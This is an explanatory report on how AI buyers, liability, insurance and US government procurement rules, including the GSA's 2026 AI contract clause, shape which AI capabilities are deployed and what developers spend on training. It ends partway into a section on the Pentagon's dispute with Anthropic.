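# Demand-side levers on AI capability: how buyers, liability and insurance affect what gets deployed

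## What buyers can decide about an AI system

Most organisations that use advanced artificial intelligence pay a specialist company for access to a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to write, answer questions, produce software and, increasingly, carry out whole tasks. A hospital, bank or ministry that buys access chooses which model to pay for, what the model may do without a person checking, and what evidence of safety to ask for before buying. Courts, insurers and the organisation's own customers affect those choices.

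Demand-side levers are the rules, costs and norms that affect those who buy, deploy, use or insure an AI system. People who study these levers disagree about whether they can reduce the pressure on AI companies to build and sell ever more capable systems, or only change the precautions that come with the systems. A more capable system is one that can complete harder and more varied tasks.

### From chip maker to end user

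An AI system reaches its users through a chain of firms. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) defines one firm as "upstream" of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work. Companies that design and manufacture chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC, are far upstream. They decide what to make and, within export law, whom to sell to. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out the computing power of those chips. They set the rent and decide which models to offer their business customers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models. They decide how much to spend on training, what to release, at what price, and which requests the model should refuse.

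The deployer, next in the chain, is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or product. *Recital 13* of the European Union's AI Act similarly defines a deployer as any person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in private life. The deployer picks the model, connects it to tools such as a customer database or a payment system, and decides which steps need a person's approval. The user at the end of the chain, perhaps a clerk or a patient, decides whether to rely on the output and how closely to check it.

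Firms rarely keep to one link in the supply chain. Amazon rents out computing power and sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud. In 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and on 1 December 2026 it released a competing model of its own, Ergo. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes Ergo as part of a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI.

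Bargaining power is uneven along the AI supply chain. Cen and colleagues worry that upstream firms can set prices because chips, data and skilled staff are so concentrated. In their map of 4,520 organisations, the best-connected are Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, though the search started from 36 model companies and so covers that part of the industry most densely. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the models for the settings where harm occurs. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) credits large enterprise customers with notable influence over model providers, and individual consumers with influence only in aggregate. A multinational can negotiate terms, while a small buyer such as a dental practice mostly has to accept what is offered or go without.

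### The levers

Five demand-side levers recur in policy proposals and in business practice. Procurement rules set conditions a product must meet before an organisation may buy it, whatever its price. Deployer liability makes the organisation that uses a system pay for harm the system causes, which adds an expected legal bill to the cost of using it. Insurance replaces that uncertain bill with a known premium, except for losses the policy excludes, which the buyer still bears. Company risk policies set which systems staff may use and for what, which rules out some purchases before anyone compares prices. Customer norms discourage some uses of AI, because a company can lose business by using it in ways its customers dislike.

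Supply-side controls, by contrast, apply to those who make chips or who train or release models. A well-known example is the US limit on exports of advanced chips, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats as governing AI through the hardware it runs on.

### Less capability, less autonomy or more safeguards

A buyer can respond to a demand-side lever in three ways. The buyer can choose a less capable model, give a capable model less autonomy by requiring a person to approve more of its steps, or keep both the capability and the autonomy and add safeguards such as testing, logs and automatic checks. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They grade it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest.

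Buyers can make these choices separately. For example, a wholesaler that handles thousands of refund claims a month could buy a cheap model that suggests answers for a clerk to correct. It could buy a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and have it draft each decision for the clerk's approval. Or it could connect the frontier model to its payment system and let it settle claims alone. The model would then be an agent, an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

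Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Amazon's Ergo costs $1 and $3, according to the list prices in Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*. If a system reads 50,000 tokens and writes 5,000 to handle a claim, Fable costs 60 cents and Ergo about 7 cents.

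The remaining figures are hypothetical. A clerk costs 50 cents a minute, takes four minutes to approve a draft from a frontier model and six to repair one from a cheap model, and catches the mistakes. In every hundred claims, an agent working alone makes one mistake that a clerk would have caught. Having a second frontier model reread the file adds 60 cents per claim, and having a clerk audit a sample adds 70 cents per claim. Together, these checks add $1.30 per claim and catch four mistakes in five.

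| Arrangement | Models | Clerk | Total per claim if a mistake costs $150 | Total per claim if a mistake costs $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, clerk corrects | $0.07 | $3.00 | $3.07 | $3.07 |
| Frontier model drafts, clerk approves | $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.60 | $2.60 |
| Frontier agent acts alone | $0.60 | none | $2.10 | $3.60 |
| Frontier agent acts alone, with checks | $1.20 | $0.70 | $2.20 | $2.50 |

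When each mistake costs the wholesaler $150, it lets the agent act alone. If a court ruling or an insurance exclusion doubles that cost, the cheapest arrangement becomes the agent with checks, at $2.50. If the checks cost 20 cents more, the wholesaler would instead go back to drafts and a clerk. The same legal change can therefore lead to more safeguards or less autonomy, depending on a small difference in what the safeguards cost.

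Neither response cuts what the wholesaler spends on frontier models. Drafting leaves it at 60 cents a claim, and the checks double it. If each mistake costs $300, the wholesaler would choose the cheap model only if the quality gap narrowed or a rule excluded Fable. If the cheap model took half an extra minute of the clerk's time instead of two, it would cost $2.32 a claim. A rule that customer data must stay on the company's own machines, for example, would exclude Fable but not Ergo, which is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

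Cheaper models perform worse than the best closed models, but the size of the gap changes over time. On software tasks drawn from its own businesses, Amazon (2026) reports a score of 65.4 for the cheaper model, Ergo, against 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra. The previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored 55.3 and 40.8. On this test at least, a company that chooses the cheaper model therefore gets more capability than the most expensive models offered a generation earlier.

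There is good evidence that companies choose to limit the autonomy of their AI systems. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how ExxonMobil, where they work, scores each AI system on two five-step scales, one for what it can do and one for what it may do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue that goal through many steps unaided, which is level four capability, but ExxonMobil runs it at level three, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but ExxonMobil allows it only to advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

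Zheng and colleagues intend these restrictions to loosen, so that a system can move up a level as checking improves, without a fresh assessment of its capability. Experienced individual users also give AI systems more freedom. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had replaced prior approval with monitoring. Most of this was software work, where mistakes are easier to reverse than in an oil well.

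### Why buyers might hold developers back

The simplest argument for demand-side levers is that developers can fund ever larger training runs only if someone is expected to buy the results. Buyers have already cut back because of cost. In the spring of 2026, technology executives were praising employees for using as many tokens as possible, but by July high bills had led them to reconsider, according to ABC News' *AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026). Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain said that token costs at the big companies it advises were doubling almost every other month. She had seen staff use Claude Opus 4.6 to write emails and said, "Not everything needs a Claude Opus 4.6." *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month.

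This is the clearest case of buyers choosing less capability without a regulator requiring it. The effect is limited, though, because many companies looked for "model routing" software, which sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to powerful models. Routing moves easy work such as emails off the frontier model, but the work that remains is the kind for which people would want a better model.

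Buyers' conditions also come with their own enforcement. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence all steer money, so a company that ignores the conditions loses the contract, the insurance cover or the investment. All four depend on reliable information, so the three researchers want developers to disclose risks in a standard form. They present these mechanisms as working alongside regulation and do not claim that markets alone could protect society adequately. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that once it is clear who bears a loss, business customers have a financial reason to prefer models that independent auditors have examined, and developers have a reason to submit to audits.

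A formula from Tomei and colleagues suggests that none of this would lead to less capable AI. They write the value of an AI investment to a firm as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the uncertainty of that return, and λ is the firm's dislike of risk. Suppose a project is expected to earn $10 million, with an uncertainty of $8 million and λ at 0.5. The firm values it at $6 million. If an insurance policy costing $1 million reduces the uncertainty to $2 million, the value rises to $8 million, and a firm that had hesitated may go ahead. Tomei and colleagues count this in favour of their proposal, since they regard uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to AI adoption.

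Their historical cases also show businesses improving their safeguards and continuing to operate. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings, owners put on new roofs and accepted higher deductibles. After scrutiny of its security, the video-call company Zoom hired outside auditors and improved its encryption.

### Why they might not

Buyers may want more capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* and Tomei and colleagues focus mostly on product safety, but a customer can insist on safety and still pay extra for capability. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, found that demand was inelastic overall, meaning usage responded only weakly to price. Hobbyists used cheap models heavily, but many users paid more for quality, and some nearly free models attracted little use because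 they were not reliable enough to build on. The study predates the summer's cost-cutting, but it fits with what routing implies, which is that companies save money by using weaker models where those are good enough and pay for stronger ones elsewhere.

The other difficulty is that the harm may fall on someone other than the buyer. If the wholesaler's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customers lose the money, and nothing in the table above changes unless they sue or leave. Recital 13 of the AI Act notes that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

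Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out the consequences in an economic model with one AI provider and several competing firms that use its product. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm may add safety training of its own, and finally they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and more training makes accidents rarer. The level of safety training at which each firm aims is

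K = (βbA / c)^(1/(1+β)),

where b is how much accidents cost the firm, c the price of a unit of training, β how quickly training reduces accidents, and A how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs. A firm does whatever part of K the provider has not already covered.

Liability affects K by changing b. With β equal to 1, doubling b raises K by about 41%. If outsiders bear all the losses from accidents, b and K are both zero. The provider then does nothing beyond its baseline either, because it earns from safety only through the fees firms will pay for it. Even when firms bear the losses, the provider may invest too little, because its training helps every customer and bargaining gives it only part of the benefit.

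Tsoy's model also predicts less AI use in one case, when a minimum safety standard is so strict that firms decline to use the product or the provider leaves the market. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the harms least likely to fall on the company that bought the system. Tomei and colleagues' formula has a similar gap, because it uses the firm's private expected return unless someone adds the harm to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends audit requirements in government purchasing. It treats a direct legal mandate as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak, but concedes that a mandate could burden developers without making anyone safer.

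## How demand for capability affects what developers train

A company that sends its easy work to a cheaper model lowers its own bill. Developers may still train ever larger models, because their training budgets depend on what they expect buyers to pay for a better model. Two researchers have framed this budgeting decision as an economics problem, and records of which models people use and pay for give some idea of how much buyers value extra capability.

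### How large a model pays for itself

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, imagine a single company that trains one model and sells its output by the token. The price it can charge is

p = ωf(q) − δt,

where p is the price of a token and t the number of tokens sold. The model's quality, q, reflects how accurately it predicts the next piece of a text. The function f turns quality into demand, ω sets how much money that demand is worth, and δ is how far the price must drop to sell one more token. A better model raises the price the company can charge at any volume of sales.

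The shape of f comes from an assumption about buyers. Each buyer has a minimum quality, and pays for the model only if it reaches that minimum. A travel agency that wants hotel descriptions has a low minimum, and an engineering firm that wants finished bridge calculations has a high one. Better models bring in new buyers, and a number called γ describes how quickly new buyers thin out as quality rises:

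f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) / γ, or ln q when γ is 0.

If γ is −1, raising quality from 7 to 8 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 2. If γ is 0, it is worth only 19% as much. If γ is above 0, demand approaches a fixed limit as quality rises.

Raising a model's quality requires the company to spend more on computation. A model has n parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learns from d tokens of text. Its quality is the smaller of an^α and bd^β, where a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses parameters and text. Both α and β are about 0.3, so doubling the parameters and the text together raises quality by only 23%. Because extra parameters don't help without extra text, the company uses a fixed ratio of ρ tokens of text per parameter. Training takes 6nd arithmetic operations, serving t tokens to customers takes 2nt, and a dollar buys E operations.

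For a model of a given size, the company earns most by selling (ωf − 2n/E)/2δ tokens. Putting that number into the accounts leaves a profit that depends only on the model's size:

profit = (1/4δ)(ωf(an^α) − 2n/E)² − 6ρn²/E.

The first term is income from sales minus the cost of the computing used to serve customers. The second is the training cost, which quadruples when the number of parameters, n, doubles. At some size, adding another parameter costs more than it brings in.

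Hao and Merrill then ask whether real training budgets fit this picture. They take growth rates from the research group Epoch AI: the computation used in training rises fivefold a year, a dollar buys 37% more computation each year, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Their theorems put an upper limit on how fast a profit-maximising budget could grow. If γ is 0, which they treat as a reasonable default, the limit is 4.11 times a year, below the actual rate of five. The limit reaches five only when γ falls to about −0.77. At that value, going from quality 7 to 8 is still worth 69% as much as going from 1 to 2. They conclude that current training spending maximises profit only if the value of extra quality barely diminishes.

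The estimate of −0.77 is fragile. The formula gives a budget in dollars, but the fivefold figure measures computation. Because computation got cheaper, spending grew more slowly, at about 3.65 times a year, which is under the limit for γ = 0. The comparison uses growth rates, so it cannot show whether the level of spending was right. It also holds ω and δ constant, as if the number of buyers had not changed.

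### If buyers valued quality less

Hao and Merrill do not work out how a change in buyers' preferences would affect training. The calculation that follows is not theirs, though it starts from their profit formula. Suppose that f is ln q, that serving customers costs little compared with what they pay, and that ln q moves slowly enough to count as fixed. Profit is then highest when

n² ≈ ω²αEf / (24δρ),

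and the training bill, 6ρn²/E, comes to ω²αf/4δ.

The training bill is proportional to the square of ω because a buyer who values quality less pays a lower price and buys fewer tokens. If cost-cutting led all buyers to pay 10% less for any given quality, the bill would fall by 19%, so a developer that had planned a $1 billion training run would spend $810 million. The model would have 10% fewer parameters, but its quality would be only about 3% lower, because quality rises slowly with size.

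A rule could affect only some buyers. Suppose buyers who make up a fifth of demand stop paying for quality above a cap, perhaps because they bar their staff from using the strongest models, and the developer can sell them an older model separately. Only the other four fifths of demand then give the developer a reason to train further, so its training bill falls by 20%.

If safeguards such as testing and logging cost 10% of what buyers would have paid, whichever model they choose, buyers still value an improvement in capability as much as before. But they buy fewer tokens, so their bill from the developer falls by 10%.

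| Change in demand | Training bill | Model size | Quality | Time for cheaper hardware to restore the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay 10% less for quality | −19% | −10% | −3% | 7 to 8 months |
| A fifth of demand pays nothing for quality above a cap | −20% | −11% | −3% | 8 months |
| Safeguards cost a flat 10% of what buyers would pay | −10% | −5% | −2% | 4 months |

The last column assumes that a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, in which case even a broad change in buyers' preferences delays a given size of model by less than a year. The delay is far shorter if training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, because a 19% cut then equals about seven weeks of growth. The quality column is hard to interpret because nobody has a reliable way to convert a 3% change in prediction accuracy into tasks that a model can or cannot do.

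Some levers could even make a more capable model more valuable to buyers. The third row applies a flat charge, as if every model needed the same amount of checking. If a more capable model needs less, a rule that requires checking gives buyers a reason to choose it. Liability that falls on buyers has the same effect wherever the more capable model makes fewer expensive mistakes.

The number of buyers matters as much as their preferences. If the number doubles and the newcomers resemble the existing buyers, δ halves and the profit-maximising training bill doubles. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses growth rates for total revenue equivalent to about threefold a year for OpenAI and four and a half times for Anthropic. If most of that growth came from new customers, it could account for the rise in training budgets even if γ is not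 near −0.77, and it would make up for a 19% cut within about ten weeks.

All of this assumes that money limits the size of a model. Hao and Merrill show that if developers run out of useful text first, the best size depends only on the amount of text and the efficiency of training methods. What buyers will pay then has no effect on size, unless it falls so low that the model is not worth training.

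### What rivals change

The company in this economic model has no competitors, and it gains from a better AI model only by attracting new buyers and charging higher prices. A real developer also takes customers from its rivals when it improves its AI and loses customers when it does not. The economic model also leaves out what a developer gains by using its own AI in research.

Zhang and colleagues measure this rivalry with weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from February 2024 to October 2026. They track each version of a model separately because a version's capability does not change after release. A frontier version, defined as one in the top tenth for capability when it appears, takes about a month to build up its use. Its share of the marketplace's revenue then halves within twelve weeks, and after a year it has lost 96%. Newer versions from other developers take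 about four fifths of the lost share, and the same developer's newer versions take between a tenth and a third.

Price cuts explain almost none of the loss, because developers rarely change a version's list price. Buyers leave for something better. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fit to the data, a version loses share at the rate

θ(1 − s)g,

where s is the version's own share, g is how fast its rivals' capability grows, and θ is how strongly capability affects buyers' choices. They measure capability in standard deviations, a unit of the typical spread among models on sale, and estimate θ at 2.74. A model that is one unit ahead of an otherwise identical rival would have about fifteen times its share. The frontier advances by roughly one unit a year. A leading developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would therefore lose about 87% of its share within a year. Even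 if every closed developer stopped at once, each would lose about 40% a year to open-weight models, assuming those kept improving.

A developer that cut its training budget alone would lose customers quickly, but a demand-side lever can affect every developer at once. If the whole market shrinks by 19%, each developer has 19% less to win, and training budgets could fall by about as much as in the single-company case, though from a higher starting point because of competition.

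Buyers could also reduce the reward for being ahead, without spending any less, by choosing on price or safety record among models that are good enough. This would lower θ, on which the reward depends. θ varies a great deal with the type of work, and Zhang and colleagues put it at 3.0 for programming and 0.5 for trivia questions. They find that a frontier version loses half its share of programming use in nine weeks, but takes 29 weeks to lose half its share of role-play, in which people converse with invented characters. In translation, they find no decline in share over the first year.

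Slow approval may have a similar effect. If a bank takes six months to approve each new version, a developer gains little from the bank by reaching a new level of capability two months before its rivals. This is an inference, since large companies with negotiated contracts are mostly absent from OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues expect such companies to change models more slowly than the software developers in their data.

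Because each version loses value quickly, developers are under pressure to recover their costs early. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier version that cost $100 million to $1 billion to train must be selling at a rate of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to repay that cost by itself. Developers can survive slower sales because a training run also produces data, methods and base models that they reuse. A developer's lead in capability lasts longer than any one version, shrinking by 40% to 50% a year.

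Current customers may not cover even these costs. For the two closed-model developers with reported finances, Zhang and colleagues find that 2025 revenue, minus the cost of running the models, was less than the value their models lost that year. The result changes if you leave out the cost of OpenAI's free users, or if you assume models lose value as slowly as ordinary software. If the shortfall is real, investors are paying for part of the training, and a fall in today's demand matters mainly because it changes how much later demand investors expect.

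Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers racing to improve their models still invest too little in capability. A better model takes profit from rivals, which is a gain for the developer but not for society as a whole. It also gives customers benefits that they do not pay for. In the main estimate, the first effect is about three quarters the size of the second. However, the calculation leaves out accidents and misuse, and the harm these do to outsiders would be the reason to slow developers down.

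### How much capability buyers use

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines records from OpenRouter with data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study how close buyers stay to the frontier. It scores models on an index that averages eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7. Half of all tokens on OpenRouter came from models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% from models scoring about 0.6 or less.

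The models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, followed by those used for science at 0.47, while the average was 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Demirer and colleagues describe programming as relying on models close to the frontier, although its average was well short of the best score. They warn that equal increases on the index may not be equally useful.

Most of the growth has been in programming. *State of AI* found that the share of OpenRouter's tokens used for programming rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half late in the year. Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of that period. Role-play used nearly as many tokens, but much of it went to cheap open-weight models. Companies' decisions about which models their programmers may use therefore probably matter more to frontier developers than similar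 decisions about chatbots or translation.

Buyers have mostly used falling prices to buy more capable models. Two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid for a million input tokens stayed close to $1 throughout 2025, while the score of the model handling the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44. GPT-4, which led the field for about a year, scored 0.24, so typical use had already moved well beyond a former leading model. A version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a passage that attributes the rise to firms using lower prices to buy better AI.

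Developers can keep charging a high price for the newest models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted trends to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that the cheapest class of model halved in price about every 1.1 years and the middle class every 1.55 years, while the most expensive class showed no steady decline. The sample is small, and Du sorts models into classes partly by price, which makes a flat price trend in the top class more likely. Still, the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that capability gets cheaper because better models arrive, while existing models keep their prices.

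A lever that adds to the cost of AI works partly by putting buyers off, so its effect depends on how strongly they respond to price. Economists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price changes by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 1.08 to 1.11 by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. A host that cuts its price by 10% can expect to process about 11% more tokens.

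That figure overstates how much a general price rise would reduce use. Customers can easily change hosts, and OpenRouter's software sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. But if every host charges more, customers can avoid the increase only by using less AI or a different model. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market to respond substantially less in the short run, which fits the weak response in *State of AI*. Zhang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 when buyers choose between different versions, though their other methods suggest a stronger response. If the elasticity for a general increase is below 1, a 10% rise in the price of using AI would cut use by less than 10%. The effect could be larger over several years, as companies decide whether to build AI into their work at all.

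Habit also slows changes in demand. In June 2025 most firms that used several models on Azure still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them. *State of AI* found that about 40% of users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a far higher share than among those who started later. Its explanation is that each model was the first to do a particular job well enough, and customers then built their systems around it. If so, buyers who have built around a frontier model are harder to persuade to accept a weaker one.

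### Tokens and revenue

Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, according to Demirer and colleagues. They say in their introduction that open models' share of tokens is consistently below 30%, but in their monthly figures it rises from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and returns to 25% by December. They suggest that buyers may still choose closed models because the tests miss some of what those models do better, or because they worry about privacy, support or reputation.

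That share is now out of date. On 2 June 2026 the investor Tunguz reported that open-weight models had 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* describes a similar change on Vercel, a hosting platform, between June and August 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had 25.2% of Vercel's tokens, just ahead of Anthropic's 24.5%.

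Revenue has moved much less, because the tokens differ widely in price. On OpenRouter from May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned nearly 96% of the revenue, according to MIT Sloan's summary of research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Closed models averaged $1.86 per million tokens, against 23 cents for open models. Nagle and Yue's working paper (2025) gives a smaller price gap, with closed models costing six times as much on average. At $1.86 and 23 cents, closed models would still earn about 78% of the revenue if their share of tokens fell to the 31% that Tunguz reported. MindStudio also says that closed developers kept most of the revenue in 2026.

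The gap between share of tokens and share of revenue can be just as large for a single model. In February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47% of OpenRouter's tokens and 83% of its paid revenue, according to Zhang and colleagues. In a typical week, the ten best-selling model versions accounted for 88% of revenue.

Token shares show how much work people give to each kind of model, and so whether buyers are choosing less capable ones. Revenue is a better guide to what developers can earn by training the next frontier model. If a company moves a million routine emails from a frontier model to an open one, many tokens move but the frontier developer loses little income, especially if the company spends the savings on programming agents.

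OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan, and its customers want to be able to switch models. Broader estimates show total spending still growing. American firms surveyed by Atlanta Fed (2026) reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or about $280 billion in all. In excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar puts spending on generative AI alone at $110 billion in the year to June 2026 for the whole world except China. Neither figure separates frontier models from cheaper ones, so it is unclear how much of the growth could pay for frontier training.

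## The US government as a buyer of AI, 2025–2026

The US federal government's AI purchases show in detail how a large buyer uses its position, because the government publishes its buying rules and lawsuits have made some of its negotiations public. Most large companies negotiate their AI contracts in private. Between April 2025 and October 2026, the government wrote rules for civilian agencies, while the Pentagon fought Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the company's own limits on military use. Many of the resulting terms require safeguards and several remove limits that developers had set, but none caps how capable a model may be.

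### The White House memoranda

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal spending, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. Regardless of how capable a model is, OMB told agencies to favour American AI, avoid contracts that make it hard to change supplier, and stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission.

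A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, an agency has to test the system, assess its likely effects, monitor it and make sure a person can intervene. The last condition limits the system's autonomy, and the others are safeguards. All of them depend on the use, not the model. An agency could use a frontier model to write routine letters under few conditions, while a much simpler model that ruled on disability claims would have to meet every one.

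In December 2025, OMB issued Memorandum M-26-04 to carry out a July executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The memo told agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favour ideological positions. Vendors had to supply a summary of the model, a user guide, a way to report bad outputs, and their acceptable use policy, so an agency could at that point read the vendor's limits on how customers use the model before signing.

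### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys on behalf of other agencies and runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts that agencies can order from. In March 2026, soon after President Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, GSA published a draft of contract clause 552.239-7001. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

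At least one agency had already met such refusals. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Under GSA's draft, the agency would not have needed Anthropic's agreement for a fix. However, GSA added that vendors need not retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor would probably have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have left in place refusals the model had learned in training.

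The March draft also contained safeguards. Vendors would have had to give agencies a way to intervene in an AI system's work, a summary of the steps it took, and a report of any security incident within 72 hours. When a vendor replaced a major version of a model, it would have had to make a reasonable effort to keep the old one running for 30 days so the agency could compare them. The draft would also have banned foreign AI outright.

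Companies objected to the draft's breadth, its ban on foreign components and the unlimited licence, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). GSA published a revision in June. The revision applied where a language model would process government data, but its duties extended through the whole supply chain, even to developers with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). It also gave vendors concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before the government ends a contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The software trade group BSA still wanted GSA to exempt most companies that only resell or host a model, and to drop the foreign restrictions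 on open-source components.

GSA settled the text of its AI contract clause in late September 2026, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that GSA adopted it as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that agencies can use immediately and that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The table lists the clause's main terms, as described by Will and in Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

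| Term | What it provides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Applies when an agency buys a language model, chatbot, agent or product with a language model as a material feature, and the model handles government data | Same duties for weak and strong models |
| Precedence | Overrides any vendor policy or terms of service that conflict with the clause | Removes vendors' limits where they conflict |
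| Notice | Vendor has seven days to report a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or worsens outputs | Safeguard |
| Testing | Government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses | Safeguard |
| Suspension | Government may stop using the model at any time | Safeguard that could also reduce use |
| Foreign control | Conditions on foreign origin and ownership, which contractors need not pass on for fully open models or open-source components | Narrows the choice of supplier |

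The clause covers less than it did in March. A consulting firm that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork is not covered unless the government receives or uses the tool, or the contracting officer decides otherwise. Subcontractors are covered only if they handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this during the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

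How much control vendors lose under the precedence term depends on what else the clause grants. If the clause gave an agency a licence to use a model for any lawful purpose, the developer's usage policy would not bind that agency as it binds a hospital that buys the model. Will's account of the final text mentions neither the licence nor the ban on refusals. If GSA dropped both, the precedence term still overrides vendors' terms on matters such as data, testing and suspension, but leaves most of their limits on use in place.

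The notice requirement does not forbid a vendor to loosen its guardrails. If a developer relaxes a filter on hacking requests on 2 November, it has until 9 November to tell the agency, which can then test the model, suspend it or keep using it. The requirement covers only changes that weaken guardrails, so a developer that makes a model far more capable without weakening them owes the agency no notice under this term.

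Testing lets agencies rely less on a vendor's own claims. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its tests secret, which would make it harder for vendors to train a model to pass them. But the tests examine only the product an agency uses, so the government learns nothing from them about a developer's unreleased models or how it protects its model weights from theft.

GSA's June draft let agencies suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with a performance problem, but the final September text sets no such limit. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor may also have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order ($1 million on a $4 million order). An agency that suspends one model can order an equally capable one, so these terms affect which vendor gets the money more than how much capability the government buys.

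The rules on open models favour American suppliers. A "fully open" model is one whose developer publishes its weights, code and training data. Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025, would probably qualify. Open-weight models such as those from China's DeepSeek do not, because the company publishes the weights without the data, so a contractor must still pass on the foreign-control conditions. Chinese open-weight models are among the cheapest available. An agency that finds them hard to buy can buy a cheap American one, such as Amazon's Ergo, or pay more for a frontier model.

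### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses including logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025.

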